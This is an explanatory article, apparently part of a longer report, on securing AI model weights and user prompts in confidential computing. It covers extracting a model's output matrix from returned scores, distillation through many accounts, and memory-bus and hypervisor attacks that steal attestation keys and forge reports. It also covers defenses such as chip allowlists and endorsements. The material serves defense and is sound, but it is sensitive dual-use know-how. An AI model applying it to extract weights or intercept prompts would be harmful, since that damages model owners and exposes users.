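Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and h contains 8,192 numbers. Each prompt produces 128,000 scores, all computed from the 8,192 numbers in h. If a customer collects the full list of scores for each of 10,000 varied prompts, at most 8,192 of those lists can be independent, and the rest are combinations of them. Counting the independent lists reveals the size of h.

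The customer can also calculate W, up to an unknown change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix A, W × A and a correspondingly adjusted h give exactly the same scores, so the customer cannot tell from the scores which version the model uses. W contains about 1.05 billion numbers, or 1.5% of a 70-billion-parameter model, and the calculation does not expose the other layers.

Providers can make this much harder by returning only text or a few of the highest token scores. They should also limit settings that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, because the resulting changes in output can reveal scores the service does not return.

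Returning only text does not prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers to imitate its behavior. Rate limits slow this down, but an imitator can open more accounts. If each account can receive a million tokens a day, 100 accounts can collect 3 billion in a month. So providers also need to check who opens accounts and whether several accounts are being used together.

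### Copies outside the inference service

Inference servers rarely hold the only copy of a model. The developer also has training checkpoints, backups, and copies on machines used for research, testing and fine-tuning. A thief can steal the model from any unprotected copy, however secure the inference servers are. At one gigabyte per second, copying a 140 GB model from a research server takes less than two and a half minutes.

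RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with strict access controls. The developer can also keep an inventory, delete copies it no longer needs, and require attestation before releasing keys for backups and research machines.

Research is harder to protect than inference because researchers change their code constantly. Allowing only audited programs would slow their work, but allowing any code they write would let any of them export the weights. A compromise is to let researchers request approved operations from a sealed server and to limit how much data it returns. Work that needs unrestricted access can take place on a few isolated machines.

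### Switching the service off

Besides shutting a guest down, the host can cut off its network or give it too little processor time to answer promptly. Asad and colleagues recommend ordinary precautions, such as spare servers, several cloud providers and contracts that guarantee a level of service. The spare servers also need approved software and a working key service, or they can't load the model when the first ones fail.

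An outage can also expose prompts if the client app sends them to an ordinary server whenever it cannot reach an attested one. A hostile host can block the attested servers so that the app sends the prompt without protection. The app should instead hold the prompt until an attested server is available, or ask the user before sending it elsewhere.

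## Which attacks defeat the hardware, and what can be done about them?

Attestation depends on the processor protecting the guest's memory and keeping its signing keys secret. In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated both protections on Intel and AMD servers. Some of their attacks need a device on the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and its memory modules, while others need only control of the host's software. Chipmakers usually fix the software attacks but have mostly declined to fix the physical ones, which they consider outside the protection they promised.

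### How encrypted memory gives away its contents

TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX encrypt memory deterministically, which means that the same inputs always give the same result:

```
ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)
```

Including the address hides whether two places in memory hold the same data, but it does not hide repetition at one address. Suppose a program repeatedly writes the answer to a yes-or-no question to the same place:

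| Write | Data | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| First | No | 8f21... |
| Second | Yes | c07a... |
| Third | No | 8f21... |

Someone watching the bus can see that the third value equals the first, even though they cannot decrypt 8f21. If they know from the program's code that the first answer was "no", they know the third was also "no". With enough known values, they can compile a dictionary of ciphertexts and use it to look up other values without learning the encryption key.

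This is especially dangerous for digital signatures. To sign a message with hash h, the common ECDSA method combines the private key d with a secret number k, which is different for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and n is a public constant:

```
signing:        s = (h + r × d) / k    mod n
rearranged:     d = (s × k − h) / r    mod n
```

Everything on the right of the second line is public except k, so anyone who learns k can calculate the private key from a single signature. Signing software typically processes k in short chunks and fetches an entry from a small table for each one. An observer who knows which ciphertext corresponds to each entry can tell which entries were fetched and reconstruct k. Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this method to recover an Intel key from one signing operation (*TEE.fail*, poster, 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy).

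Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks. Sakurai explains that it changed an input to the encryption at every write, so writing the same data again produced new ciphertext. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this protection when it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The protection is hard to extend to that much memory. By a rough calculation, a processor that kept an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block would need 64 MB of counters for 512 MB of memory and 128 GB for 1 TB. It would also have to check a counter whenever it read a block.

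Without such counters, the processor cannot distinguish the latest data in a block from an old copy. Both weaknesses are in the encryption hardware, and Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot fix them. Software can compensate by storing a changing counter next to the data in each encrypted block. A reader comment on Schneier on Security quotes one such scheme, which adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data, doubling the memory a program needs.

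### Reading keys from the memory bus

Researchers watch the memory bus by inserting an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. They must also control the host's software to place the target's data on that module and choose when the target runs.

In WireTap (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University monitored servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, to attack Intel's SGX, including its attestation keys. Their equipment cost about $1,000 (Keysight, 2025).

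The same universities and a researcher from the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail in October 2025. It extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for this at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using secondhand parts and tools that a hobbyist might own.

The researchers took the Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a fully patched system. This key certifies the attestation keys that sign Intel quotes. They then created their own attestation keys, certified them with the stolen key, and signed TDX reports for software that ran outside any TEE.

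A forged TDX report also defeats the check on the GPU. The verifier relies on approved software in the guest to link the two reports, but that software may not be running if the TDX report is forged. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own. They passed attestation for two applications built on dstack, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. A customer's prompts would have gone to an unprotected machine even though every check had succeeded.

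The TEE.fail attack recovered private signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. The paper does not report stealing AMD's attestation key, which stays in the separate security processor. But the same method could also expose the key to a model's weights, so AMD servers are not safe from it either. The Hacker News reported in 2025 that there was no evidence that TEE.fail had been used outside research.

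### Making the processor use old data

An interposer can also change what the processor reads. Battering RAM, from researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can replace a guest's encrypted data or restore an old copy. The device costs less than $50 and works on DDR4 systems. According to Keysight, it gave the researchers access to SGX memory and let them falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD had already introduced checks against BadRAM, a related attack from 2024. The interposer gets past them because it starts redirecting addresses only after the server has started (The Hacker News, 2025).

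DDR5's new command format blocks that trick. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another way to exploit the lack of freshness protection. An interposer makes the memory silently discard a write. If a guest replaces the value 3 with 5, the memory still holds the encrypted 3, and the processor later reads and decrypts it without an error. The parts cost $159, and the attacker needs only one brief visit to install the device.

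On Intel TDX, the researchers used this against the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. Intel's TDX module clears each new table before use, but when the device discards the writes that clear it, the table keeps entries the attacker put there beforehand. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory.

In one demonstration, the researchers switched another customer's guest into debug mode, copied its memory unencrypted, and restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of changing the debug flag. In another, they replaced a malicious guest's launch measurement with an approved one. The TDX module then signed a report containing the false measurement, so the attacker did not need to steal a key.

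| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the device does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Watches the bus | Steals SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects memory accesses | Reads and changes SGX memory, falsifies SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Watches the bus | Forges SGX and TDX reports, takes signing keys from SEV-SNP guests |
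| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | Reads TDX guests' memory and falsifies their measurements |

Intel recommends cryptographic integrity mode, an optional setting on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode also stops DDRop from reading another guest's memory, but not from falsifying the measurement of the attacker's own guest. A key service that relies on TDX reports could therefore still release the weights to a malicious program. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that DDRop has a more limited effect on SEV-SNP and that no simple software patch is possible.

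None of these devices reads the GPU's own memory, but an attacker does not need access to it, because the weights pass through the guest first.

### Attacks from the host's software

An attacker who controls many hosts could use a software attack on all of them without visiting the data center. Such an attack also falls within the threat model, since AMD and Intel designed their confidential virtual machines to withstand a hostile hypervisor.

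Some AMD processors let the hypervisor read a guest's encrypted memory, which reveals repeated ciphertexts without an interposer. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, the 2024 HyperTheft attack used ciphertext side channels to extract a model's weights. AMD has since added ciphertext hiding to its Zen 5 processors, an option that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted guest memory. It does not hide ciphertext on the memory bus, and Chuang and colleagues had it switched on when they extracted the OpenSSL keys.

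#### Corrupting AMD's ownership table

SEV-SNP relies on the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner and access permissions of each page of memory. The security processor sets up this table when the server starts. An attacker who interferes with that step can make the hardware enforce the wrong rules afterwards.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains that RMPocalypse, disclosed in October 2025, exploits a gap in coordination between the main cores and the security processor. Fabricked, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, changes how memory traffic is routed inside the processor so that the security processor's writes to the table are lost. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time and let the host read guests' memory and forge attestation reports.

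The most recent of these attacks, *Mior* (2026), diverts the same writes to a device the attacker controls. The server starts without an error, but part of the real table remains uninitialized. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, the researchers switched on debugging for a guest that prohibited it, then read and changed its memory. This succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In the second, they copied a harmless guest's measurement into a malicious guest, so the malicious guest's attestation reports described the harmless software.

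The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. A cloud provider controls both, and AMD's threat model treats both as untrusted. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable but could not modify the BIOS on those systems.

#### Leaking and redirecting a guest

Skyfall, which researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week of November 2026 as Mior, reads data left in the processor's cache. When the hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start, part of the guest's saved state is already in the cache, and the usual cleanup does not happen. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test guest, but they had made the attack easier by changing the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a hypervisor could instead use a known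 method to step through an unmodified guest until the key appears.

StackWarp lets a host running another thread on the guest's processor core move the guest's stack pointer, which tells a program where to find its temporary data and return addresses. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), researchers used the resulting errors to run code in the guest's kernel and to recover a private key from one faulty signature. The researchers advise operators to install AMD's updates and consider turning off hyperthreading, the feature that runs two threads on one core.

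#### Attacks on TDX

TDXRay, the attack that recovers prompts from a tokenizer's memory accesses, is also a software attack by the host. Other researchers have found flaws in the TDX module itself. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes CVE-2025-27572, which involves speculative execution, where the processor runs likely instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. A malicious guest can make these instructions access memory that the module should not read. The access leaves traces in the cache, from which the guest might recover the module's memory one bit at a time. Intel has published an advisory on the flaw.

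The following table lists some of the main software attacks disclosed in 2026 and the response to each:

| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker controls | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January | Hypervisor and a thread on the guest's core | Microcode updates in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | April | Hypervisor and BIOS | Firmware updates |
| TDXRay | April | Hypervisor | Intel advises programmers to write code that resists side channels |
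| Mior | November | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | SEV firmware dated August 12, with platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall | November | Hypervisor | Microcode dated August 12, with platform firmware planned for November |

A relying party can require fixes to AMD's SEV firmware and microcode by raising the minimum TCB version it accepts. But AMD tells customers to get the BIOS update from their server's manufacturer, so a relying party that raises the minimum immediately may have no acceptable servers for a while.

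Raising the minimum also fails if the attacker has the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys. In that case, the relying party has to reject the chip itself. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports a way to extract this secret, using software alone, from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both respond to the interposer attacks mainly by saying that such attacks fall outside what their hardware is designed to protect against. Intel says that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. It cites a 2021 paper in which it had already stated this limit, and it did not plan to add WireTap or Battering RAM to the public list of vulnerabilities. Intel's response to the TEE.fail attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), left that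 position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

Vendors can still fix an attack that they exclude from the threat model. In December 2025, AMD released firmware against a physical attack that could run unauthorized code on its security processor, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as outside the threat model too. Firmware could help there, but the weaknesses behind TEE.fail and DDRop are in the memory encryption hardware.

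Both companies disclosed the exclusion before these attacks appeared, so they have not broken a promise. Whether the exclusion is acceptable depends on who has physical access to the server.

Most attackers cannot get physical access to servers in a large cloud. An article reproduced by Wombatech (2025) describes the physical and supply-chain protections at Amazon, Microsoft and Google as extremely robust. An attacker who has taken over the hypervisor remotely would still need physical access to attack the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways to get it: a dishonest technician, tampering while the server is in transit, and a government order. The cloud firm could also install an attack device itself. A TEE in a large cloud therefore protects well against remote attackers and most employees, but the customer still has to trust the firm to guard its machines and not attack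 them. That is reasonable for many companies, since they would otherwise have to trust the firm with everything.

The exclusion is much harder to defend on a customer's own premises. The hospital with a licensed model can open its server at any time and does not need to hide the equipment from anyone. If it used TEE.fail on an Intel server, it could extract the provisioning key, forge a report for its own public key, and receive the data key for the weights. The equipment costs $1,000, which is little compared with the value of a valuable model. The hospital may not want to steal the weights, but the model owner wanted hardware protection so that it would not have to rely on the hospital's intentions. Current processors also do not meet RAND's condition on physical attacks for SL4 and SL5.

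In an open network, the exclusion removes the protection users came for. Some blockchain and computing networks let anyone with a valid attestation report join, wherever their machine is, so a dishonest participant can have full physical access to the server. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, in which every participating server keeps the same master key inside SGX. They extracted one server's private key and used it to obtain the master key, with which they could read data from the whole network. An AI service that sends prompts or weights to unknown hosts faces the same risk, and if all its servers share a key, one successful attack is enough to expose the data on all of them.

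### The chip's identity in a forged report

Until manufacturers change the encryption hardware, relying parties can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from machines in guarded places. This may seem useless against someone who can forge reports. But an attacker with one chip's stolen key cannot choose which chip the report names. On Intel, the chain of signatures looks like this:

```
Intel's keys            sign   "this provisioning key belongs to chip 17"
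stolen provisioning key signs  the attacker's attestation key
that attestation key    signs  a report with false measurements
```

The attacker can write anything in the last two lines, but changing 17 to 16 in the first would invalidate Intel's signature, and the attacker can't produce a new one without Intel's private key. Using chip 16's genuine certificate would also fail, because it contains a different provisioning key that doesn't match the signature on the attestation key. The verifier can therefore trace even a forged report to the chip whose key the attacker stole.

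Suppose a model owner's allowlist contains chips 1 to 16, all in a guarded data center. An attacker who buys chip 17 and extracts its key can forge perfect measurements, but the verifier rejects the report because chip 17 is not on the list. The same check stops the falsified measurements from DDRop, since the TDX module signs them with the keys of the machine under attack. If someone steals chip 5's key, the model owner can remove chip 5 from the list and keep using the other 15. Apple's hardware ledger for Private Cloud Compute works on this principle.

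AMD's certificates for chip-derived keys also identify the chip. But the host can mask the chip ID in an AMD report, so a verifier that checks the ID against its list has to reject reports that omit it.

### Proving who holds a machine

A model owner with 16 servers can compile such a list by hand. A customer of a large cloud cannot inspect thousands of machines and needs someone else to vouch for them. Several mechanisms provide this:

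| Mechanism | Who vouches for the machine | Processors covered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) | AMD, for a registered cloud firm | AMD SEV-SNP | Intended for cloud firms |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX | Depends on Intel's identifiers and attestation software |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The cloud firm, through a TPM | Confidential virtual machines with a suitable TPM | Adds the TPM's delays and vulnerabilities |
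| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of independent organizations | Machines in its registry | Registration is costly and needs a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization the verifier trusts | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA | The verifier has to trust that organization's physical security |

A report signed with a VLEK shows that AMD issued the key to a particular cloud provider. For Intel machines, the owner signs a certificate containing the machine's identifier, and the verifier checks that Intel's certificate contains the same identifier.

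The 2025 paper *Proof of Cloud* proposed DCEA, which ties the guest's report to a TPM on the cloud provider's host that the provider certifies as its own. Sakurai cites delays of about 300 milliseconds for a quote from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper, keeps a signed public registry of chip IDs and locations. Its members may visit a machine in person or attach a tamper-evident radio tag before they add it.

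Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor (September 2026), also relies on a certificate that the organization signs for each chip ID. The certificate is public, but an attacker who copies it cannot use it with a report from another chip. The organization can also revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. In Sakurai's tests, the additional check took 5.2 milliseconds for TDX and 5.5 for SGX, which is negligible compared with the time to start a server. Sakurai tested CCA with emulated evidence because no production hardware was available.

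All these mechanisms depend on accurate records. If an organization sells a server and forgets to revoke its certificate, verifiers will still accept the machine after the sale. A thief could also extract the provisioning key from an Intel server before a data center buys it. Once the data center endorses the chip, the thief can forge reports elsewhere that contain an approved ID. Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's SGX information when the organization installs the machine, so that the old keys no longer work, and leaves resettable identifiers to future work.

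An endorsement also doesn't stop the organization itself from attacking the machine. In the hospital's case, the certificate would correctly identify the hospital as the machine's owner, but the hospital is the party the model owner is worried about. To keep the machine away from the hospital's staff, the hospital and the model owner could place it in a data center run by a company they both trust and accept reports only from chips that company has endorsed.
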